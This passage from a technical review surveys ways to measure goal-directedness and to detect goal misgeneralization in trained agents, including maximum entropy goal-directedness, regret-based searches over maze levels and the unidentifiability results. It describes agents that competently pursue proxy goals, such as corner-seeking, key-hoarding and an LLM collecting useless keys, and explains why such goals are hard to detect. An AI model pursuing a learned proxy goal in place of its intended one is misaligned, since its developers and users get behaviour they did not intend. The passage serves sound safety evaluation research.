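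The score can also miss agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. A mouse that hoards keys visits one key after another, and a mixture of single-square goals explains that path poorly, just as it did for the triangle that switched balloons. To detect the hoarding, a tester would need to add a goal such as "collect keys" to the set or use the version that lets the goal change, which Langosco and colleagues left out.

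### Where the calculation stops being practical

Langosco and colleagues say their definition is limited in practice because it is generally hard to define a useful prior over goals. The corridor example shows this difficulty on a small scale, and the difficulty grows quickly with richer goals. If the mouse could want any combination of 300 squares, there would be about 10⁹⁰ goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) similarly points out that tests for telling agents from non-agents assume somebody has already defined both classes, though there may generally be many ways to interpret a given system as an agent.

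Langosco and colleagues also warn that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. The method has to find the best action for every goal in every position the policy visits. In a small maze, this only requires finding shortest paths, so a search could cover 300 goals in each of 10,000 mazes. In a game like CoinRun, the mixtures would need a capable player for each goal, which would mean training hundreds of agents.

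Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to avoid these calculations by training a classifier. They generated 10,000 small decision problems, each with 10 states and 4 actions. For half of them they computed an optimal policy for randomly chosen rewards, and for the rest they picked a random policy. They then trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it gives a policy a 0.9 probability of belonging to the optimal group, the ratio of the two explanations is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The most predictive feature was whether the policy stayed put in a state, so a search could raise the score with levels that merely keep the policy moving.

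Another solution is to drop the comparison. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's internal states can be read consistently as beliefs that it updates correctly and acts on optimally. This test needs no set of rival devices, but it requires full knowledge of the system's internal workings and allows no mistakes. A mouse would fail if it took one turn that was wrong given its own beliefs and goal.

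The last limit Langosco and colleagues give is that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into the division between agents and devices. For example, the football policy TiZero controls ten players. A tester could treat the team as one agent with one goal, or each player as an agent with its own goal. A pass that looks pointless for the player may make sense for the team. The mixtures do not determine which description to use, and the two could lead to opposite verdicts on the same run.

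## How can the strength of goal-directedness be scored?

Comparing agents with devices requires choosing a set of devices and a prior weight for every goal, and either choice can determine the result. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, requires neither. It keeps Dennett's idea of judging a goal by how well it predicts behaviour, and scores how strongly a policy's behaviour points to a goal by comparing the goal's predictions only with blind guessing.

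A prediction also needs an assumption about how good the agent is at achieving the goal. Assuming perfection would rule out every agent that makes mistakes, so MEG considers every level of success:

1. Write the goal as a utility function, U, which gives each outcome a number. Consider every average utility that some policy could achieve, from the worst to the best.
2. For each of these averages, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This model policy assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does on U.
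3. Measure how well each model policy predicts the observed behaviour, and keep the best one.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess, which gives every available action the same probability.

Accuracy here is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model policy gave to the action the agent took. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. As a formula:

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log 1/|dom(D)| ) ]

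D is one of the agent's decisions, Pa_D is what the agent observes when making it, and |dom(D)| is the number of actions available. E_π is the average over the behaviour of the agent's policy π, and the maximum is over the model policies π′ from step 2.

### The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the formula with a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse observes where it is and makes one move, towards the cheese or away from it. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a single decision, the model policies all have the form

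π′(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where s is the observation and d the action. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the model policy guesses, and as β grows it chooses the better action more and more reliably. A negative β describes a policy that prefers the worse action.

If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. (The paper labels the matching model policy with 0.8, which is the probability, not the utility.) The model policy also chooses the cheese 80% of the time when β = log 2 ≈ 0.69. Its accuracy is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess between two actions has an accuracy of log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the model predicts it perfectly at β = ∞, and the score is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69.

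| Share of moves towards the cheese | Average utility | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |

As the mouse's preference for the cheese strengthens, the score rises slowly at first and then steeply, because a slight preference is barely distinguishable from chance. The score is also symmetrical, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it.

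### What the score guarantees

Multiplying every utility by the same number, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged, which matters because the units of a utility function are arbitrary. Older methods of inferring goals put the utility function directly into the formula above with β fixed at 1. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, this gives an accuracy of −0.13 with utilities of 1 and −1, and −0.018 with utilities of 2 and −2, so the same mouse appears to want the cheese more. MEG uses the best-fitting β, so doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the score the same.

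The score lies between 0 and the sum of log |dom(D)| over all decisions. A policy that moves at random scores 0. A policy gets the maximum score if it is the only best policy for its goal, or the only worst one. When many policies are equally good, following one of them is weaker evidence that the agent was trying, and the score is lower.

A system that cannot affect the utility scores 0. In the earlier example where walls seal off the corner, a mouse therefore scores 0 for pursuing the corner, whatever it does. A search that uses MEG discards such mazes without a separate check.

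### Computing it over many steps

In a maze the mouse makes many decisions, and the model policy has to look ahead. MacDermott and colleagues compute it by working backwards from the last step with a method called soft value iteration:

Q_t = E[ U_t + (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_t+1) ]

Q_t is the value of an action at step t, and the sum runs over the actions available at the next step. The second term is larger for actions that leave several good options open. As β grows, this term approaches the value of the single best next action. The model policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q_t).

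To find the best β, the algorithm compares the agent's average utility with that of the current model policy. It raises β if the agent's average is higher, lowers it if the agent's average is lower, and stops when the averages match. Accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower peak.

The algorithm uses only the agent's average utility, so two policies with the same average get the same score, however differently they move. For a named goal, MEG measures the agent's success and converts it into how hard it would be to do that well by chance.

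The conversion is easy to work out when the goal is all-or-nothing, as in the corner reward from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let P again be the success rate and b the base rate, here that of a mouse that moves at random, in a maze where every move has a certain outcome. The most random policy with success rate P makes all successful sequences of moves equally likely, and all failing ones equally likely. Compared with guessing, it makes each successful run P/b times as probable and each failing run (1 − P)/(1 − b) times as probable. The formula then reduces to

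MEG = P log(P/b) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − b))

With b = 0.5 and P = 0.8, this again gives 0.19. The measure includes the base rate, which a tester had to subtract by hand in the candidate-goal score.

### When nobody knows the goal

MEG can also be measured when the goal is unknown. The tester chooses a class of utility functions, such as every function of the mouse's position, and the score is the highest MEG that any of them achieves. One of the paper's examples is a content recommender that someone suspects of influencing its users' preferences in an unknown direction.

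The algorithm represents the utility function as a neural network and adjusts it along with β:

1. Start with a random network and a value of β.
2. Use soft value iteration to compute the model policy for the network's current utility function.
3. Adjust β as before, by comparing average utilities.
4. Change the network's parameters so that it gives higher utility to the states the agent visits more often than the model policy does, and lower utility to those it visits less often.
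5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a stopping condition holds.

The result is only a lower bound on the true score, because a neural network's accuracy can have many peaks as its parameters change, and the algorithm may stop at a low one while a better utility function exists. If the environment is too large to calculate the values exactly and the tester estimates them by sampling, the lower bound is itself approximate.

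Averaging over goals, as Orseau and colleagues do, penalises a large set of goals because each one gets less weight. Taking the maximum has no such penalty, since adding goals can raise the score but never lower it. A rich enough set will therefore make almost any regular behaviour look purposeful.

The paper also proves that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. This allows scoring over a shorter period, since an agent working towards something next week must show signs of it in its behaviour by tomorrow. But a high score for "be on this square" may only mean that the square is on the way to something else.

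### Two experiments on a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, avoiding a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square further up than its move would take it. The goal square gives a reward of 10, each cliff square −10, and every other square −1. For the unknown-goal version, a small neural network assigned a utility to each square.

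In the first experiment, the agent moved at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise chose the best action. The researchers raised ε from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Share of random moves (ε) | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the behaviour becomes more random, as they should. But with 10% random moves, the agent scores about eleven times as high for a goal learned by the network as for the goal it was pursuing. The known-goal score depends only on average reward, and near a cliff a few slips are enough to lower that to a level that much clumsier policies can reach. The network can probably avoid this problem and predict the agent's usual path better by giving the cliff a milder penalty.

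In the second experiment, the agent played optimally while the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to a strip of up to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-goal score roughly halves as the task gets easier, apart from a small rise at the end, because more policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. The unknown-goal score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the strip, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true utility function does.

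The first row also illustrates the lower bound. The network should be able to represent the true reward, or something close to it, so the unknown-goal score ought to be at least 37.8, but the average over several runs was 34.3.

### What a search needs besides the raw score

These experiments measure agents in one fixed environment. To use MEG as a fitness function, a tester has to correct it in three ways. The table below uses invented numbers to apply the all-or-nothing formula to the five mazes from the candidate-goal example and two new ones, F and G. In F, the mouse gets stuck at the start of a small maze where a random mover reaches the corner in 60% of runs. In G, the corner is so far away that a random mover reaches it once in 10,000 runs. The mouse reaches it in half of its runs and never finds the cheese.

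| Maze | P | b | Regret | Raw MEG | MEG × regret | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheese sealed off | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: stuck at the start | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C: runs to the corner, not the cheese | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 2.38 | 2.14 | 0.71 |
| D: cheese in the corner | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.65 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| E: starts beside the corner | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
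| F: stuck in a small maze | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| G: distant corner | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 0.42 |

**Regret.** The raw score ranks D above C, although the mouse in D does exactly what the designers wanted. This is because MEG measures how strongly behaviour indicates a goal, and pursuing the intended goal well is also strong evidence of one. Multiplying the score by regret moves D down. Langosco and colleagues similarly combine goal-directedness with low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they do not formally define how low the reward must be. A search that multiplies by regret needs no threshold, but a tester who wants to count the cases afterwards still has to set one.

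**Sign.** In F the mouse has broken down, yet it scores 0.92, because a random mover would have reached the corner more often and the formula treats the difference as avoidance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest in a footnote multiplying the score by −1 whenever the policy does worse on the goal than a random one. The search can then set negative scores to zero. In the unknown-goal version this step is unnecessary and could do harm, since "keep away from the corner" may be the wrong goal that the agent has learned.

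**Length.** The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. With four possible moves it is 1.39 per step, or 177 for a run of 128 steps. In G the mouse reaches the corner only half the time, but it outscores C because the corner is so hard to reach by chance. A search would therefore drift towards distant corners, as with the log ratio. Dividing by 177 doesn't help if every maze has the same time limit, because it leaves the order unchanged. Dividing by log(1/b), the highest score possible in each maze, lowers G to 0.42 but gives E a perfect 1, because even a perfect corner-seeker could score only 0.11 there. A compromise is to divide by log(1/b) or 3, whichever is larger. A mouse scores 3 by always reaching a corner that a random mover finds in one run out of 20.

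With all three corrections, the fitness is

max(0, signed MEG) / max(log(1/b), 3) × regret

and C comes first, followed by G.

For all-or-nothing goals, MEG gives a similar result to the simpler score, (P − b) × regret. MEG is more useful when success comes in degrees, as with hoarding keys, because the tester can use the number of keys as the utility without deciding how many count as success. It shares the simpler score's weakness in winding corridors, so setting b still takes several reference policies. It can also combine a visit to the corner in one run with a missed piece of cheese in another, unless the candidate goal is defined as "reach the corner without collecting the cheese".

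### Correcting the unknown-goal version

When the goal is unknown, multiplying the goal-directedness score by regret can mistake clumsiness for pursuit of the wrong goal. The clumsy agent in CliffWorld was pursuing the intended goal, but the product would be large because the agent had a high unknown-goal score and lost reward through its slips. The tester can separate the two cases by working out how well an agent that pursued the fitted goal perfectly would do on the intended goal. If it would do well, the real agent's losses come from clumsiness, and if it would do badly, the fitted goal is the problem. A search could calculate both agents' regrets and use the smaller.

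A bigger problem is that MEG can score a broken agent above a purposeful one. Suppose the square where the mouse pushes against a wall for 50 steps has only one wall. Pushing is the only move that keeps the mouse there, so the utility function "be on this square" predicts every step, and the mouse gets the maximum score of 50 × 1.39 = 69. Another mouse walks 20 steps to the corner and spends the other 30 pushing against one of its two walls. Either wall would keep it in the corner, so the model policy gives the mouse's actual move a probability of at most one half on each of those steps, and it scores at most 20 × 1.39 + 30 × 0.69 = 49. The device explanation of Orseau and colleagues largely dealt with this case, but MEG has no such explanation.

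One remedy is to fit the utility function on runs from some starting points and score it on runs from others. For the broken mouse, the fitted function rewards the squares where it got stuck, so it predicts that the mouse will walk to one of them from a new starting point. The mouse gets stuck where it is instead, and the prediction does worse than guessing. For the mouse that wants the corner, the fitted function should predict the new runs well. Scoring on new runs also guards against fitting a utility function to chance movements, which is likely when a tester has only ten runs per maze. Nobody appears to have tested either correction.

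### The limits MacDermott and colleagues name

Computing MEG requires running other policies in the environment, so recordings of an agent's behavior are not enough. An automated search already has a simulator, so this requirement hardly restricts it.

The amount of computation is a more serious limit. In a maze of 13 by 13 squares with 128 steps and four moves, one pass of soft value iteration takes about 87,000 small calculations. With 100 adjustments of β, a search through 10,000 mazes would need about 87 billion, which an ordinary computer can manage. But MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may well be intractable in high-dimensional settings, and their experiments used 40 squares and a laptop. In CoinRun, as with the agent explanation, a tester would have to train policies and repeat the training as the utility function changed.

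The result also depends on which variables the utility function can use. If it can reward the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what that policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore find it uninformative to score a language model by the text it produces. If the function leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low, as it would be for the key-hoarding mouse if utility depended only on position. They conclude that a low score shows a lack of evidence of goals, not necessarily a lack of goals.

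Finally, MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where it was measured. Two policies that differ in a single action at the start can end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour after a distribution shift, while a spurious one should fail, but they leave this to future work. A search over levels could supply the shifts if a goal were fitted in some levels and scored in others, though it is unclear whether that would be enough to identify the goal.

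### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only describes how well a chosen formal model fits a system. They ask, for example, whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still go for cheese it could only eat later. Each answer corresponds to a different utility function, and the number of candidates grows with every detail.

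In CliffWorld, MEG gave the highest scores to the narrow goal of reaching the nearest squares, although the researchers had built the agent for the wider one. MEG scores the narrowest goal that fits the agent's behaviour highest, so the best-scoring utility function isn't necessarily the agent's goal. This is a smaller problem for a search, because both goals would send the mouse to the same place in most mazes, and the perfect-pursuer regret would flag either one if it led away from the cheese.

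Their other main objection concerns settings with several agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other intends, and calculating this takes exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell. This would make it hard to score the football policy TiZero against opponents that adapt, but a tester can treat opponents that do not change as part of the environment, which mostly removes the difficulty.

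### Later measures

Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to separate optimised policies from random ones. They prefer a version of their measure that uses sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few states. Sparsity stands in for simplicity and limits the contrived goals that could explain any behaviour.

They tried the idea on a simulated taxi, training 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart, but tests of whether such classifiers had learned to recognise goal-directedness were inconclusive. In one test, they altered trained policies so that half of the time a policy would have stayed put, it moved instead. The classifier rated these altered policies as more goal-directed than ordinary trained ones, so the earlier worry about levels that merely keep a policy moving applies here too.

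Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. They estimate a model's capabilities in separate tests, work out how well a model with those capabilities could do on a larger task, and compare this with how well it actually does. They tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and most fell short of full goal-directedness.

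MEG can't distinguish a mouse that wants the cheese but navigates badly from one that navigates well but doesn't want the cheese, because both score low for the cheese. Suppose the maximum reward in a maze is 1, and a mouse earns 0.1 when tests of its navigation suggest it could earn 0.9. Lack of skill explains only 0.1 of its regret of 0.9. The remaining 0.8 is a better fitness signal than plain regret, and it serves the same purpose as comparing the mouse with a briefly tuned copy. It doesn't show what the mouse was doing instead, so the search would also need MEG or a candidate-goal score.

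Capability also complicates the results of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, chose an optimal move while navigating grids one move at a time. Accuracy fell as the grids grew larger and had more walls, which reflects the difficulty of the task more than what the model was pursuing.

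Their most useful test for this purpose added an object that looked like a goal but had no value. When the grid contained a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. If it would otherwise have taken each path half the time, the all-or-nothing formula gives a MEG of about 0.06 for "get the key", out of a possible 0.69. That is a weak pull, but the model reached the goal less often with the key present (71.4% of runs) than without it (75.5%) in otherwise identical grids.

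## Must the wrong goal be known in advance?

The useless key could draw the language model off its path only because the researchers had put it in the grid. They already had a wrong goal in mind and built a test for it. Every score that tries to separate a wrong goal from incompetence needs a similar decision about which goals to consider, and a formula shows how the decision can go wrong in either direction. Let 𝒢 be the set of wrong goals that a tester allows, and score each level by the goal that fits best:

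score(θ) = regret(π, θ) × max over G in 𝒢 of success(π, G, θ)

The search finds only the wrong goals that somebody listed in 𝒢. Success is scored from 0 to 1, after subtracting the base rate. If 𝒢 contains only "reach the corner", a mouse that seeks long corridors scores close to 0 unless a corridor happens to end in the corner.

If 𝒢 contains every possible reward function, it includes "touch this wall", which gives a reward of 1 for each push. The mouse that gets stuck and pushes against the same wall for a whole run of 50 steps collects 50, the most any policy could, so its regret for that goal is 0 and its success is perfect. Subtracting the base rate makes almost no difference, because a mouse moving at random would make the same 50 pushes about once in 10³⁰ runs.

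Every deterministic policy has a reward function that rewards whatever the policy does. If the tester allows such functions, success is always 1, and the score reduces to regret, which doesn't separate competent pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence. The tester therefore needs a set of goals that leaves out "touch this wall" but includes whatever the agent learned. The only sure way to choose that set is to know what the agent learned, which is what the search was meant to find out.

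### What an agent without flaws would reveal

The best case for a tester is an agent that always acts optimally for its goal. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out how much of such an agent's reward function an observer can recover, and distinguished two obstacles to recovering it.

**Representational unidentifiability** comes from reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, since only the units and the starting point differ. This kind is harmless except when the reward is the same everywhere. An agent with that reward has no reason to prefer any action, so it may do anything, including exactly what a cheese-seeker would do. No number of experiments can rule out this indifference.

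**Experimental unidentifiability** arises when two reward functions differ, but the agent's behavior in the environments tried so far is consistent with both. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y when that adds no steps. A second maze shows that y has some value to the agent. In a third maze, the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. With a discount factor of 0.8, this would mean that y is worth at least a fifth as much as x.

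A tester who can build any environment, even one with impossible physics, can remove all of the experimental ambiguity about an agent's goal. The tester first has the agent choose between staying on one square forever and switching to another, and runs these comparisons as a knockout tournament to find its most and least valued squares. To measure any other square, the tester offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst squares, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. One environment can hold many such choices, so in a 13-by-13 maze, 8 environments would find the best square, 8 the worst, and 7 more would fix the value of every other square to within 1% of the range between best and worst.

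In practice, testers can usually move only walls and objects. For that case, Amin and Singh propose choosing each new maze by how much it is guaranteed to shrink the set of reward functions that still fit the agent's behaviour. In their 10-by-10 grids, where rewards went up to 10, the best method that used a single maze still misjudged the reward of its worst square by more than 5 on average. Their rule for choosing mazes could serve as a fitness function, because it favours levels where the remaining goals call for different behaviour.

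All of this assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. Suppose a broken mouse repeats the same action whatever it sees. In the tournament it would stay on x when offered y, and stay on y when offered x. An optimal agent would do this only if it valued the two equally. After enough comparisons the tester would reasonably conclude that the mouse has no preferences. The goal "touch this wall" fitted the mouse's behavior perfectly only because the tester had looked at one maze.

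The goal of a partly competent mouse is harder to infer. If the mouse wants the cheese but can't get through narrow zigzags, an observer who assumes optimal behaviour will conclude that it dislikes zigzags. Watching it in more mazes would only strengthen this impression.

### Why a preference for simple explanations is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what happens without that assumption. They were concerned with inferring people's preferences, but the argument applies to any policy. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both parts. At least four pairs fit the mouse at the wall:

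| Reward function | Planner | What the pair amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each push against the wall | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Competent pursuit of a wrong goal |
| 1 for reaching the cheese | Pushes against the wall whatever the reward | Right goal, no competence |
| 0 for everything | Pushes against the wall whatever the reward | No goal |
| −1 for each push against the wall | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Perfect self-sabotage |

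All four predict the same action in every situation, so no search over levels can tell them apart. Their first theorem shows more generally that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy.

Preferring simpler pairs can't confidently rule out every contrived one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the policy takes 1,000 bits. A short addition, of perhaps 50 bits, can run that pair's planner on its reward function, define a new reward for doing whatever the planner outputs, and attach the planner from the first row. In the resulting pair, the agent wants to do exactly what it does. This pair takes at most 1,050 bits, which is too close to the shortest for a preference for simplicity to reject it with confidence.

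The same reasoning applies to opposite descriptions. "Wants the corner and plans well" and "hates the corner and plans as badly as possible" differ only by two minus signs, so they are about equally simple.

They also argue that a sensible account of a person is longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify all of the person's biases. This is a conjecture, and it may not hold for a mouse in a maze, where "wants the corner and takes the shortest path" could be among the shortest descriptions. Even then, the other results imply that this description would be only about as short as its contrived rivals. The difference in length depends on the programming language, and one could choose a language in which the sensible account is by far the shortest. But that choice would be an assumption about which explanations are sensible.

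They conclude that an observer has to add what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about goals or planners that don't come from observing the agent. People make such assumptions constantly, which is why they often agree about what someone wants and where that person is being irrational. The scores for goal-directedness also depend on such assumptions. Orseau and colleagues assume an agent that usually takes the best action and otherwise slips at random, and maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) assumes an agent that is more or less reliable. Neither model allows for an agent that makes the same mistake every time. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes mislead methods of this type, and the mouse at the wall repeats one mistake 50 times.

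The matched levels and brief tuning that can accompany a candidate-goal score rest on another normative assumption, that if the mouse can find cheese in the corner of a maze, it has the skill to find it elsewhere in much the same maze. This is plausible, and a tester can support it with more experiments, but someone could always insist that the mouse has a stranger planner that lacks this skill.

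### What training leaves open

Langosco and colleagues point out that the same difficulty arises in training when the agent meets situations that distinguish two goals only after training. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity, and their definition requires the intended utility function, U, and its rival, Ũ, to have exactly the same optimal policies in training.

One of their examples is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. If every training label is right, "give the correct answer" and "give the answer the engineer would give" have the same optimal policies in training. The two goals lead to different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

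Their lemma, that a training method with no preference among fully capable agents may then produce one that pursues Ũ, has a three-step proof:

1. Take an agent that behaves optimally for Ũ everywhere, including outside training.
2. Because of the ambiguity, its behaviour in training is also optimal for U, so the training method might produce it.
3. Somewhere outside training, every optimal policy for Ũ does very badly on U, so there the agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

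So a perfect training record is no evidence that the agent learned U instead of Ũ. The lemma doesn't give the probability of the bad outcome, and it depends on what the developers know, because a training method counts as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. If they had good evidence that their method favours the intended goal, the lemma would not apply.

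The same circularity arises here, because ambiguity is defined for a pair of goals. Developers can check whether training separates "reach the cheese" from "reach the corner" only if they have thought of the corner. If they allow any goal, they will always find ambiguity. For example, when every training maze has the cheese in the corner, "reach the cheese if it is in the corner, and otherwise touch the nearest wall" has the same optimal policies as the intended goal. Developers could add mazes with the cheese elsewhere, but someone could write a new exception for any kind of maze still missing.

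The definition also misses some real cases. "Collect keys" and "open chests" have different optimal policies in training, because an agent that cares only about keys would leave chests unopened. Yet the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on this task went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

### Narrowing the set of goals

Three restrictions help, although none removes the problem entirely.

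**The proxy must have earned high reward in training.** Langosco and colleagues reason that an agent that did well in training must have been pursuing something correlated with the intended goal there. A tester can check a candidate goal by simulating an agent that pursues it perfectly in the training mazes. An agent pursuing "reach the corner" would collect nearly all the cheese, while one pursuing "touch the wall beside the starting point" would collect almost none, so the wall goal can't explain the mouse's success in training. This restriction is the most useful one for the wall example because it rejects the invented goal without requiring anyone to list the real one.

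It doesn't reject the goal with an exception for cheese outside the corner, and that goal earns full reward in training. To exclude it, the tester also has to rule out goals that switch exactly where training ended, which is another normative assumption. The assumption seems reasonable, but a real agent could learn such a goal.

The tester also has to decide how much training reward is enough. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner of the maze. Agents still used the corner as a proxy for the cheese unless the region was quite large, even though going there did not always lead to it. Requiring a perfect training score would therefore exclude proxies that agents do learn, such as hoarding keys.

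MacDermott and colleagues represent the goal as a utility function and let the tester choose which variables it may use. If it may use the mouse's position, the goal "be on this square" fits a stuck mouse perfectly, so the restriction fails. If it may use only whether the mouse reaches the corner, the stuck mouse scores close to 0.

A tester who defines candidate goals without the agent's own actions rules out the reward for doing whatever the policy does. But leaving out any variable also rules out real goals that depend on it, such as hoarding keys or seeking long corridors.

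**The search can use regret alone.** Regret uses only the designers' own reward function, so the results on unidentifiability don't apply. But it doesn't separate incompetence from competent pursuit of the wrong goal, since the stuck mouse and the corner-seeking mouse both have high regret.

The restrictions work best in sequence. The tester first searches for levels by regret, then looks for goals that fit the behaviour, use sensible variables and would have earned high reward in training. No simple goal meets these conditions for the stuck mouse. The tester should record such levels as unexplained rather than as incompetence, because the right goal may be missing from the set of candidates.

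If a mouse gets stuck against a wall, the tester could also lift it off halfway through the run and put it down ten squares away. A mouse whose goal was to touch that wall would take the shortest path back, while a broken one would probably get stuck somewhere else.

### Missed goals and invented goals

Suppose a search by regret returns 1,000 levels. The mouse acts incompetently in 700, runs to the corner in 200 and follows long corridors in 100. If the tester checks only for the goal "reach the corner", they correctly label 200 levels but miss the 100 where the mouse follows corridors, a third of all the wrong-goal levels. If the tester accepts any goal, they miss none but label all 1,000 levels as pursuit of a wrong goal, 700 of them falsely.

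False labels waste the tester's time, but a missed goal can stay in the agent after release, so a broad set of goals is better while searching. A short list is safer when reporting results, because one goal in a broad set may happen to fit the behaviour of an agent that has merely broken down.

### When the search finds nothing

An empty result is only weak evidence that the agent lacks the candidate goal, because the search may have missed the levels that would show it. With random sampling, a tester can calculate the chance of missing them. If one level in 10,000 would expose the goal, a sample of 10,000 levels has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 30,000 has a 5% chance. A reasonable rule is therefore to sample 3N levels to rule out a goal that one level in N would expose.

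The calculation doesn't apply to a search that mutates earlier levels, because the levels it produces aren't a random sample. The calculation also depends on which levels the generator can produce. If the generator always puts the cheese in the corner, no number of levels will distinguish an agent that seeks the cheese from one that seeks the corner.

A tester can find out how much an empty result means by running the same search on an agent known to have the wrong goal. For example, the tester could train a mouse with a reward for reaching the corner and search for levels that expose that goal. If the search finds many within its budget, an empty result for the real agent is fairly strong evidence against that goal. If it finds none, the search is too weak for an empty result to support any conclusion. Neither outcome is evidence about goals that nobody listed.

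A search for high-regret levels that finds none rules out more than a search for a known wrong goal. If the mouse has low regret throughout a set of levels, no wrong goal is making it lose much reward there, even one nobody has thought of. The mouse could still have a wrong goal that leads it to the cheese in those levels but could lead it elsewhere in a kind of level the search never reached.

### Do the published cases show a learned goal?

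Hadshar holds that the published examples conclusively show only *behavioural* goal misgeneralization, because observers have to infer the goal from what an agent does. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the paper by Shah and colleagues, took a similar view in an interview for Hadshar's review. She called the term a shorthand and said that "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal". The agent may just be following a wrong heuristic. Hadshar also gives the opposing view that the distinction may not matter, since a sufficiently capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever its internals.

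Langosco and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They acknowledge that other goals might explain their agents' behaviour, such as heading for a tall, left-facing wall in CoinRun, but reply that for their purposes it is enough to show that a plausible proxy exists. This is fair, because they asked only whether training on the correct reward guarantees that an agent will pursue it. An agent that skips the coin and competently goes somewhere else shows that it does not, whichever proxy the agent follows.

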